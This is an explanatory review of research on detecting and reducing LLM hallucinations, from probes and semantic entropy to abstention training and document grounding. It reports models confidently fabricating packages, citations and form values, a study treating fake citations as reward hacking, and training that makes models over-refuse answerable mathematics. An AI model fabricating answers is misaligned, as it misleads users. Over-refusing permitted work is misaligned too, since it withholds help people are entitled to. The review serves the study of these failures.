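A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, a developer asks the model many questions with known answers, records the hidden states at a chosen layer, and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then fits the classifier, often a logistic regression, to these examples. Once trained, the probe needs no reference answer and adds almost no computation.

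Building a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, so the developer needs either the weights or a provider that exposes the activations. Users of ordinary chat services have neither. The known-name features in Gemma, which can suppress a refusal, are a related internal signal and require the same access.

Probes can catch errors that a model repeats. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.92 on TruthfulQA, while semantic entropy based on five answers reached only 0.58. However, the errors on TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions, and a probe that recognises them may not recognise a typical value that a model fills in when it doesn't know the real one.

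Darshan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on repeated errors. Two of their models were diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. For these two models, a classifier that tracked when the model settled on its answer, and how confidently, separated repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.60–0.79, compared with 0.34–0.52 for disagreement between answers. The classifier needed only one run of the model, but repeated errors remained harder to detect than varying ones.

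The main weakness of probes is that they may not work on new kinds of question. In the tests of semantic entropy, a classifier trained on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.687 when its training questions matched the test questions, and did worse when they came from another dataset. A freight firm would have to test a trivia-trained probe on questions about its own software before relying on it. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which gives it an advantage on unfamiliar subjects.

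If a firm trains a probe by labeling every correct answer as good, the good answers will include correct guesses, and the probe may learn that typical answers about schedulers are usually right. To detect missing information, the probe should instead learn to separate subjects the model has information about from subjects it cannot have information about. Invented names could supply examples of the second group, but the probe would need a separate test on real private names.

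*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to two ways of doing internal checks with less computation. One is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy, so that the system doesn't have to sample many answers. Such a probe would presumably also miss repeated errors, since it is trained to reproduce a score that misses them. The other is to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. A system could use that prediction to decide whether to search for documents before the model writes anything.

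### Comparing several models

If one model repeats a wrong answer, another may give a different one. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to extend semantic entropy, pooling answers from several models and calculating one entropy for the whole pool. Suppose two models are each asked ten times how many attempts Tidewheel makes, and one always answers three while the other always answers five. Each model's own entropy is 0, but the pooled entropy is −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69. If both models always answer three, the pooled entropy is also 0.

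Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 models on 11 sets of questions, with about 40 answers per question in total. Among teams of strong, similarly capable models, pooling answers improved AUROC by an average of 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member, so the gains were modest for anyone who already knew which model was best. Pooling also often cost less, because a team could include cheaper models. The researchers suspect that pooling helps strong models because they make more intelligent guesses, which vary less between attempts.

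Pooling only works when the models make different mistakes. Darshan and colleagues' two diffusion models both got some of the same questions wrong. One model repeated its error on 248 of these questions, and the second gave varying answers to 181 of those 248. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have exposed many of the repeated errors. But the second model gave varying wrong answers far more often than any other in the study, so a different partner might have exposed fewer.

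Other evidence suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or the same architecture, and between more accurate models. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than they seem.

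Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested models on subjects that do not exist. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept in a field such as physics and marked one of four options as correct. Another model then answered the question without seeing which option was marked. Across 13 models, the answers matched the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

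None of these models could have known the answers, so they must have shared some expectations about what a correct option looks like. Some of these expectations were superficial, since the longest option was often the "correct" one, but no simple rule the researchers tried explained all of the agreement. The researchers answered some of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. This is good evidence for shared schemas in models from 2024, but choosing the same one of four options is easier than producing the same answer without being given any.

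Different models sometimes invent the same names in open-ended answers to coding requests. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) examined nearly 200,000 such answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. All five invented the same 104 names of software packages (bundles of code that programmers install). A lookup in the official registry would expose these inventions. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, found that 55% of invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. Package names often follow conventions, which may lead different models to the same invention.

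Models that share a schema often make the same error. For Tidewheel, several models might well agree on exponential backoff because they learned about schedulers from similar text. Their agreement would add little support for that answer, though disagreement would be a useful warning.

A comparison that takes less computation uses a second model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this measure beat the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The method takes one pass through the second model and no further sampling, but it requires that model's token probabilities. Almost any model would assign a high probability to a typical claim about a scheduler, so this check has the same weakness as pooling.

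### Changing the name

The invented-name comparison from the test on unpublished documents can also check a single answer without an answer key. The user opens a new conversation and repeats the question with an invented name, such as "Fernwheel", in place of Tidewheel. If the answers are the same, the name probably contributed nothing to them.

Someone who can sample repeatedly could compare the two sets of answers with a simple measure:

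D = ½ Σ |p − q|

For each answer, p is the share of replies about the real name that give it, and q is the share of replies about the invented name that do. D is 0 if p equals q for every answer and 1 if the two sets of replies have no answer in common.

| Question | Real name, ten answers | Invented name, ten answers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many attempts does the scheduler make? | Tidewheel: three (9), five (1) | Fernwheel: three (8), five (2) | 0.1 |
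| Of which European country is this the national music? | Fado: Portugal (10) | "Lirano": Italy (6), Spain (3), Portugal (1) | 0.9 |

These answers are invented for illustration. With only ten answers for each name, a D of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Using this comparison to check a single answer is an untested inference. The closest published suggestion is in the 2024 semantic entropy paper, which proposes varying questions with "counterfactual scenarios" as a possible extension. Experiments on models' internals also support the idea. When Saynova and colleagues blocked information from the subject's name inside the model, answers based on heuristics hardly changed. Changing the name in the question is a similar test that doesn't require access to the model's internals.

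Identical answers wouldn't show that the answer about the real scheduler was a guess, because a model may know that a public scheduler uses exponential backoff and guess the same for Fernwheel. The check is more informative for unusual details. If a model says that the real scheduler retries every 11 minutes but does not say this of Fernwheel, it probably has some information tied to the real scheduler's name.

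If a model answers differently when an invented name replaces the real one, that does not prove it knew the real answer. The real name may hint at an answer, as a Japanese-sounding name may suggest baseball, so the invented name should be similar in style. A familiar name can also prompt a wrong answer where an unfamiliar one would not. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with the wrong paper but declined to answer about a less famous researcher, so the name-swap check would have wrongly suggested that it knew the answer about Karpathy.

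To test the check, researchers could ask a model about public facts it knows, public facts it gets wrong, and private facts it cannot know. They would then measure how well D distinguishes the known facts from the rest, and report the results for typical and unusual facts separately.

### Choosing a check

The choice depends mainly on access. The costs below are for one short question, in addition to the original answer.

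| Access | Check | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Ask again with permission to say "I don't know" | One answer | May discourage correct answers |
| Chat window | Ask about an invented name | One answer, or about 20 to calculate D | Untested as a check on single answers |
| One model, called by a program | Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus grouping | Misses repeated guesses |
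| Several models | Pooled entropy | Depends on the models and number of answers | Misses shared guesses |
| Token probabilities from a second model | Cross-model disagreement | One pass through that model | Typical claims look probable |
| Weights or hidden states | Probe | Almost none after training | May fail on new subjects |

Grouping can noticeably increase the computation semantic entropy requires. If ten answers all differ, the procedure needs 45 comparisons, each in both directions. If they all agree, it needs only nine. For numbers and other short answers, a program can compare the text directly.

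Some systems use another model to judge each answer instead. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five small judges that cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. They matched or came close to a large model on factual errors and errors about a supplied text, but did worse on logical errors. None was best for every type of error, so a firm should choose a judge by the errors it most needs to catch. A judge without Tidewheel's documents still cannot verify claims about Tidewheel.

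Any threshold also needs testing on the subject in question. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* warns that entropy thresholds chosen on a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions will not transfer directly to real use. It also found that its entropy signal was reversed for citations, so users should look those up.

All these checks are more useful for questions about a rare disease than for questions about Tidewheel. Someone asking about the disease can't know in advance whether the model learned the relevant facts. The freight firm already knows that a public model has no information about Tidewheel, so it can treat every specific claim as a guess without running a check.

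## How to train a model to admit what it does not know

Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance unprompted, so that an employee asking about Tidewheel doesn't have to check the answer for signs of a guess. At first, developers fine-tuned models on examples of admitted ignorance. More recently, they have used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. The newer methods prevent many wrong answers to questions about public subjects and cause models to withhold fewer right answers than the earlier methods did. Their effect on guesses about private subjects is still unknown.

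### Labels for questions the model fails

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The trained model still answers every question but labels each answer as sure or unsure, so a developer can withhold the unsure ones.

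The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subject areas left out of training, a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights scored 77.3 out of 100 on one set of factual questions, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The version with 7 billion weights scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision doesn't measure how many right answers a user would lose.

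The labels can mislead when the model guesses correctly from what is typical of the category. If the base model guesses "exponential backoff" for an unfamiliar scheduler that does use it, the training example teaches the model to add "I am sure". A second version of R-Tuning sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the label "unsure". A model that gives the same typical answer every time would again learn to add "I am sure".

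In 2024, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues instead added a special token for "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary. During further training on ordinary text, they moved probability to this token where the model's prediction was wrong. This method also counts a lucky guess as a success.

Fine-tuning of this kind can make a model refuse many questions it could otherwise answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of R-Tuning that replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the model fails a question in all 256 attempts. A model fine-tuned this way on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83.0%.

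Succeeding once in 256 attempts is also weak evidence of knowledge. Someone guessing a person's birthday at random 256 times would be right at least once about half the time (1 − (364/365)²⁵⁶ ≈ 50%). Schedulers retry jobs in only a few common ways, so a model guessing how a particular scheduler does it would nearly always be right at least once and be counted as knowing.

### A separate reward for abstaining

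TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, scores a correct answer +1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model produces a group of answers to the same question.
2. A second model compares each answer with the reference and assigns its score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
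4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, scored 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The average score is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so an abstention is half a point above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and one wrong one, the average is +0.5 and an abstention becomes less likely. Training with this scoring therefore encourages abstention on a question whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, whereas right-or-wrong scoring never favours it.

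Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B without search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning variant | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
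| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL removed about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about one right answer. The R-Tuning variant abstained nearly as often but less selectively, removing only 20 wrong answers and losing 12 right ones. TruthRL lost more right answers with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, that model's wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

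The results on difficult questions are encouraging. Wei and colleagues selected CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, even with retrieved documents. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. However, these were still public questions of the kind used in training.

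The reward for abstaining affects how readily a model declines to answer. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell further, from 56.6% to 50.5%. That tradeoff might be acceptable in a hospital but probably not in a quiz app.

Other researchers have had trouble with the same scheme. *KARL* (2026) found in experiments that when a model fails most questions early in training, groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions can dominate, so the model quickly learns to abstain. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops. The paper calls this an "abstention trap", because the model never learns which questions it could have answered.

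*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstention even more credit, with 1 point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a set about Wikipedia subjects of varying popularity, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model could get full marks under this rule by never answering. According to the paper, Qwen3-8B keeps the answers it is confident about because doing so changes its behaviour least.

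### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can instead attach a probability to each answer, and training can reward it for getting the probability right. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence c and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

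Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If 70% of the schedulers in training use exponential backoff and the model can't tell which ones do, it does best to name exponential backoff with 70% confidence. That figure is right on average for those schedulers, but it could be far off for in-house ones.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aim for faithful confidence rather than calibrated confidence. Their method, RLMF, also asks the model to judge how well it has done. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and the researchers expected that a model trained to judge its performance would also improve it. The procedure has six parts:

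1. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to put a confidence score after each sentence.
2. The model answers practice questions from PopQA and rates how well its hedges match its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model gives several responses to each question. Agreement between responses supplies an estimate of its intrinsic confidence in each sentence.
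4. Each response earns a reward for stated scores that match intrinsic confidence. Smaller parts of the reward cover correct answers, calibration and format.
5. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, meaning close to its intrinsic confidence. The program compares this prediction with the actual share.
6. If a response is more faithful than the group average, the program increases its advantage, and increases it most when the prediction was accurate.

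The last two parts use the formula

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

For responses of above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose that part is 0.20 and 80% of the scores are faithful. If the model predicts 80%, then Z = 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.40. If it predicts 30%, then Z = 0.75 and the advantage is 0.35. A self-judgement that is wrong by 50 percentage points therefore loses only a quarter of the bonus. The main comparison with standard reinforcement learning removes the whole bonus, so it can't by itself show how much of the gain comes from self-judgement and how much from the extra weight on faithful responses.

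The researchers tested the models on ten sets of questions. In the table, faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, and a lower Brier score is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
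| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The gains carried over to other kinds of questions. With standard reinforcement learning, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.75 on PopQA but fell as low as 0.20 elsewhere. With RLMF, it was at least 0.82 on all ten sets, which include mathematics and general exam questions. Average faithfulness was 0.80 or 0.81 when PopQA was replaced in training by mathematics problems, questions about whether something is answerable, or hallucination detection. The much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70 with the MetaFaith prompt.

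A separate model then turns the scores into hedges, with little loss of faithfulness (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen). Human judges preferred its wording to that of an earlier fine-tuning method in 95–98% of comparisons, depending on whether they judged variety, naturalness, helpfulness or fit.

RLMF made some answers more accurate, but it is mainly a way to flag doubtful answers. The main results don't count abstentions, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. The averages also mix popular and obscure subjects.

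This training target would reward a model for stating a consistent but wrong schema-driven guess with full confidence, because such an answer counts as faithful. The rewards for correctness and calibration can counteract this, but only on questions where the trainers know the answer. Liu and colleagues' method could in principle make a model more certain of a consistent guess about Tidewheel.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

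A developer could also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* in October 2026. Each question came with a threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so an answer was worth giving only if its chance of being right was above τ.

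For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained four versions, each with three random seeds, on 504 trivia questions. The versions differed in how many responses the program compared at once and in whether the reward changed with the threshold.

The filters worked on answers from the original model. The simpler one asked that model whether its answer was true, then used 500 questions with known answers to convert the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" into an estimate that the answer was correct. The other, called a selector, was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. The researchers trained it to predict whether an answer was correct, using four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and then calibrated it on the same 500 questions. Both filters showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct was above the threshold.

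The table gives approximate numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was new to every system.

| System | TriviaQA: right, wrong | Average score | NQ-Open: right, wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45, 34 | −0.14 | 15, 42 | −0.28 |
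| Best reinforcement-learning version | 22, 6 | +0.01 | 5, 5 | −0.02 |
| Simple calibrated filter | 16, 5 | +0.02 | 4, 7 | −0.03 |
| Learned selector | 26, 4 | +0.04 | 5, 4 | −0.01 |
| Always abstaining | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed nearly nine in ten of the original model's errors but also withheld about four in ten of its right answers. It gave far more right answers than the simple filter and no more wrong ones. Refitting the simple filter on the same 8,000 labels didn't help, so the gain came from what the selector learned about questions and answers.

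On NQ-Open, a system that never answered would have scored higher than any of these. The selector still told right answers from wrong ones better than chance (AUROC 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the simple filter), but its probabilities were too high. Of the answers it showed at the 0.85 threshold, about 89% were right on TriviaQA and only 66% on NQ-Open. Both datasets contain ordinary factual questions in English, so a developer should expect at least as much trouble with questions about private software.

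Despite this comparison, reinforcement learning may still be useful for this purpose. Results varied so much between seeds that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of the training choices helped. In their earlier tests, a reward with penalties did much better than a right-or-wrong reward on both sets. TruthRL got better results using different data, settings and grading. The selector took 1.9 hours in total to train, against 23.7 for the reinforcement-learning runs, but it adds a scoring step to every answer.

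Some of the apparent errors were correct answers worded differently. The researchers checked 150 responses and found 40 that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting these labels left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. On NQ-Open, the correction brought the selector's score to about zero, so there is still no evidence that it does better on that dataset than abstaining every time.

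### When a guess from the category earns reward

All these methods learn from whether an answer is right, and a typical answer is often right. Suppose the training questions cover ten unfamiliar public schedulers, seven of which use exponential backoff. In each group of eight responses, the model names exponential backoff six times and abstains twice. With scores of +1, 0 and −1, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

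| Scheduler's actual method | Average score | Advantage of guessing | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff (7 schedulers) | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Another method (3 schedulers) | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The advantage of guessing, averaged over the ten questions, is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = +0.10, so training makes the guess more likely even though the model has no information about any of these schedulers. If only 40% of in-house schedulers use exponential backoff, always guessing it would give 60 wrong answers for every 100 schedulers.

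A larger penalty for errors would discourage this guess, but not a guess that is right 95% of the time in training. A very consistent guess is also hard to discourage, because if all eight responses name exponential backoff, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, even when they are wrong. Terven and colleagues describe the same problem with their thresholds. When every response in a group attempts an answer, raising the penalty lowers all the scores equally and changes nothing.

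Models such as Gemma 2 have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If most guesses about unfamiliar names fail in training, a model might instead learn to abstain whenever a name is unfamiliar, which would help with questions about Tidewheel. The outcome probably depends on how often typical answers to the training questions are right.

No study seems to have tested whether a habit of guessing learned in training carries over to questions about private tools. Kang and colleagues showed that a model's default answer to unfamiliar questions follows the answers it saw in fine-tuning, but they tested it on the same kinds of question they trained it on. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same reward, one on unfamiliar subjects where the typical answer is usually right and the other on unfamiliar subjects where it is usually wrong, and then ask both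 about real private tools. If the first copy guessed more often, the habit would have carried over from training.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) has the closest design. Its premise is that an invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it, so post-training may reward invention. To separate the effect of this reward from missing knowledge, the study compares questions that have well-known citations with questions that have none. It also follows the same base models through successive stages of training, which could show at which stage invention increases. However, it studies citations, which are easier to check than a company's settings.

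*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested open-weight models without internet access and found that those released in 2026 cited far more than those from 2025. The number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs of older and newer models, and several-fold in three of them. The paper conjectures that developers had rewarded the newer models for citing sources when they had search access, and that the models kept citing without it. Its experiments don't isolate this cause from other differences between the models.

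### Invented citations over time

The longest record of progress also concerns citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou repeated this test at Stanford for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), which checked 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. In an account of the study, also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) puts the rate for the best current models at or near zero.

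Queen and Zou fitted a trend to each finding and called it expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The finding on fabricated citations had expired, though some models still produce them. Those on invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects, the errors most like a guess about Tidewheel, had only weakened.

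The study compares models by release date, so it doesn't show which change in training made the difference. Newer models may know more real papers, abstain more often, or both. Similarly, the Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience don't show how their developer achieved them.

Progress has also been uneven. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that fabricated citations fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but concluded from a second family of models that newer versions aren't always more accurate. The rise in *ResearchMath-14K* came from difficult mathematics without search, where a model is much more likely to run out of real papers to cite than in a short literature review.

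Meanwhile, fake references have become more common in published work. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some of the fake references may come from paper mills or deliberate misconduct. These figures are consistent with the Stanford study because they depend on how many people used AI to write and which models they had at the time. The newest models came out months later.

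### Evidence to ask for

A developer who says that training has fixed the problem should be able to show how many right answers, wrong answers and abstentions the model gave on the same questions before and after training. A fall in wrong answers means little on its own, because the R-Tuning variant also gave fewer wrong answers but became useless at mathematics. The developer should also report over-refusal, measured by making the model answer the questions it abstained on.

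The buyer should next ask for a comparison with cheaper methods, including a prompt that permits "I don't know", a calibrated filter, and abstaining every time. The buyer should set the penalty for a wrong answer according to the harm it would do. The buyer also needs results from several training runs, because in Terven and colleagues' experiment the same training choice could look helpful or harmful depending on the seed.

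Tests on new public questions are useful but not enough for a firm with private tools. The firm should also ask for results on private subjects, with separate scores for questions where the typical answer is right and questions where it is wrong. The invented figures below show why.

| 100 questions of each kind | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Private tools, typical answer right | 85 | 0 | 15 |
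| Private tools, typical answer wrong | 0 | 85 | 15 |

A model with no information about the private tools can't tell the second group from the third, so it guesses equally often in both. The 85 right answers therefore show the same fault as the 85 wrong ones, even though the first two rows look excellent. A successfully trained model would abstain on nearly all the private questions in both groups, or describe what is typical of such tools and admit that it has no information about the one in question.

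The developer should run these tests with search both on and off, because a model that has learned to cite what it finds may behave differently when it finds nothing.

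## How to work with private software and company records

A firm that wants accurate answers about Tidewheel can't rely on a model's training, so it has to supply the facts and check how the model uses them. Routine-sounding requests and rigid forms make invented details more likely, and a model can misstate a rule even when it has the right files. Supplying documents, checking names and allowing empty fields all help, but each misses some errors.

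### Requests for things that don't exist

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models notice when a programming request is impossible. They wrote 270 such requests, some for algorithms that contradict a theorem and others for software packages that nobody has published. They also wrote 91 similar but feasible requests, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. They gave all 361 to 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

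The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so they were not too cautious.

One request named "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, all of which would suit a real package that loads settings from a file. In total, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real.

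Models fabricated an answer for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent npm package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real package's name. They seem to detect odd-looking names much more easily than plausible names that refer to nothing. "Tidewheel" looks like an ordinary name for software, so nothing in its spelling would keep a model from fabricating an answer.

Larger models were much better at recognising requests for things that are theoretically impossible. They fabricated answers to 32% of these requests, compared with 84% for the smallest models. The difference was smaller for plausible packages and features that don't exist (61% compared with 88%). The study did not include closed models, which may do better.

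Fabrication also varied with the wording of the request. Models fabricated 64% of the time when asked for a firm's internal documentation and 43% of the time when the request came from someone learning the language. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a request for internal documentation sounds like work somebody has already approved. The size of the effect is uncertain because each request appeared in only one wording. The gap between internal documentation and the two most question-like wordings was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. PhantomBench's questions that assumed a term existed also led to more fabrication. A system that automatically turns work tickets into prompts may therefore get more invented answers than an employee who asks a question.

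Sometimes a model warns that a package may not exist or that a task may be impossible, then writes the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues call this hedged compliance. An example would be a made-up settings file for Tidewheel introduced with "this may differ in your version". Hedged compliance accounted for 19% of the hallucinated replies, while 66% were confident and had no warning.

The three models that hallucinated least included a warning in 29% of their hallucinated replies, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The researchers suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. This is a conjecture based on comparing different models, and the judge agreed with human labels on only 67% of replies when classifying this behaviour. The warning helps someone who reads the whole reply, but not a developer who copies only the code. One remedy the researchers propose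 is a tool that withholds code whenever the model has expressed such a doubt.

### Forms that demand an answer

Companies often have models fill in forms, for example to turn support tickets into database records. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what happens when a form has a field for information that the input doesn't contain. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question was how people had reacted, and the only honest answer was that the input didn't show it.

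Usman put such questions to 13 models and varied only the answer format. In free text, GPT-5.5 described a reaction in one of 40 trials. When a form required it to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, it made up an answer in all 40. It also listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

The same thing happened with support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials. But it never made up a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". Fields with a fixed list of choices are riskier because they don't let the model express uncertainty.

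The 100% figure reflects the form as much as the model. If every permitted value is an invention, the model must either invent something or break the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format in all 40 trials on social media posts by writing an explanation instead. That is honest, but it could crash a program that expects a completed form.

A firm could easily create this problem when it catalogues its own tools. If the form requires a retry method and offers only "fixed delay" and "exponential backoff", a model with no information about Tidewheel has to pick one, and nothing in the database will show that it guessed.

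### Narrow rules stated as general ones

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search and edit files. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on documentation tasks from open-source software projects. For each task, the agent received a project's code and documentation, along with a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. It then had to update the documentation or decide that no update was needed.

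The researchers audited 1,267 updates. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, such as an invented option, but 36.6% contained a technical inaccuracy, often about something real. One agent wrote that Helm 4, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. That is true of new installations, but those created with Helm 3 keep the older method unless someone switches them. The agent explained this later in the update, but anyone who read only the opening statement would have learned the wrong default for those installations.

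Liu and colleagues also examined how each agent worked. In 33.1% of cases, the agent found related material but stopped before reaching the code or test that would settle the question, then filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 26.3%, it turned partial evidence into a broader or different rule. These causes were not clearly related to how long the agent worked, so giving an agent more time may not help.

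These errors are closely related to schema-driven confabulation. The model takes most of the answer from a file and fills in the rest from convention. The errors are hard to spot because every name in the answer can be real. For example, an agent might read on a page that Tidewheel makes up to seven attempts at report jobs, then write that it makes up to seven attempts at every job, including payments.

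### Giving the model the documents

An employee can paste documents into the prompt, or a program can use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds. Web search works similarly for public subjects, and experiments with it show how much sources can help.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models difficult questions in four fields, and two follow-ups to each. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For programming, the judge instead looked for replies that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of claims that were hallucinated or, for programming, the percentage of replies with such an error.

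| Field | Claude Opus 4.5: without search → with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking): without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

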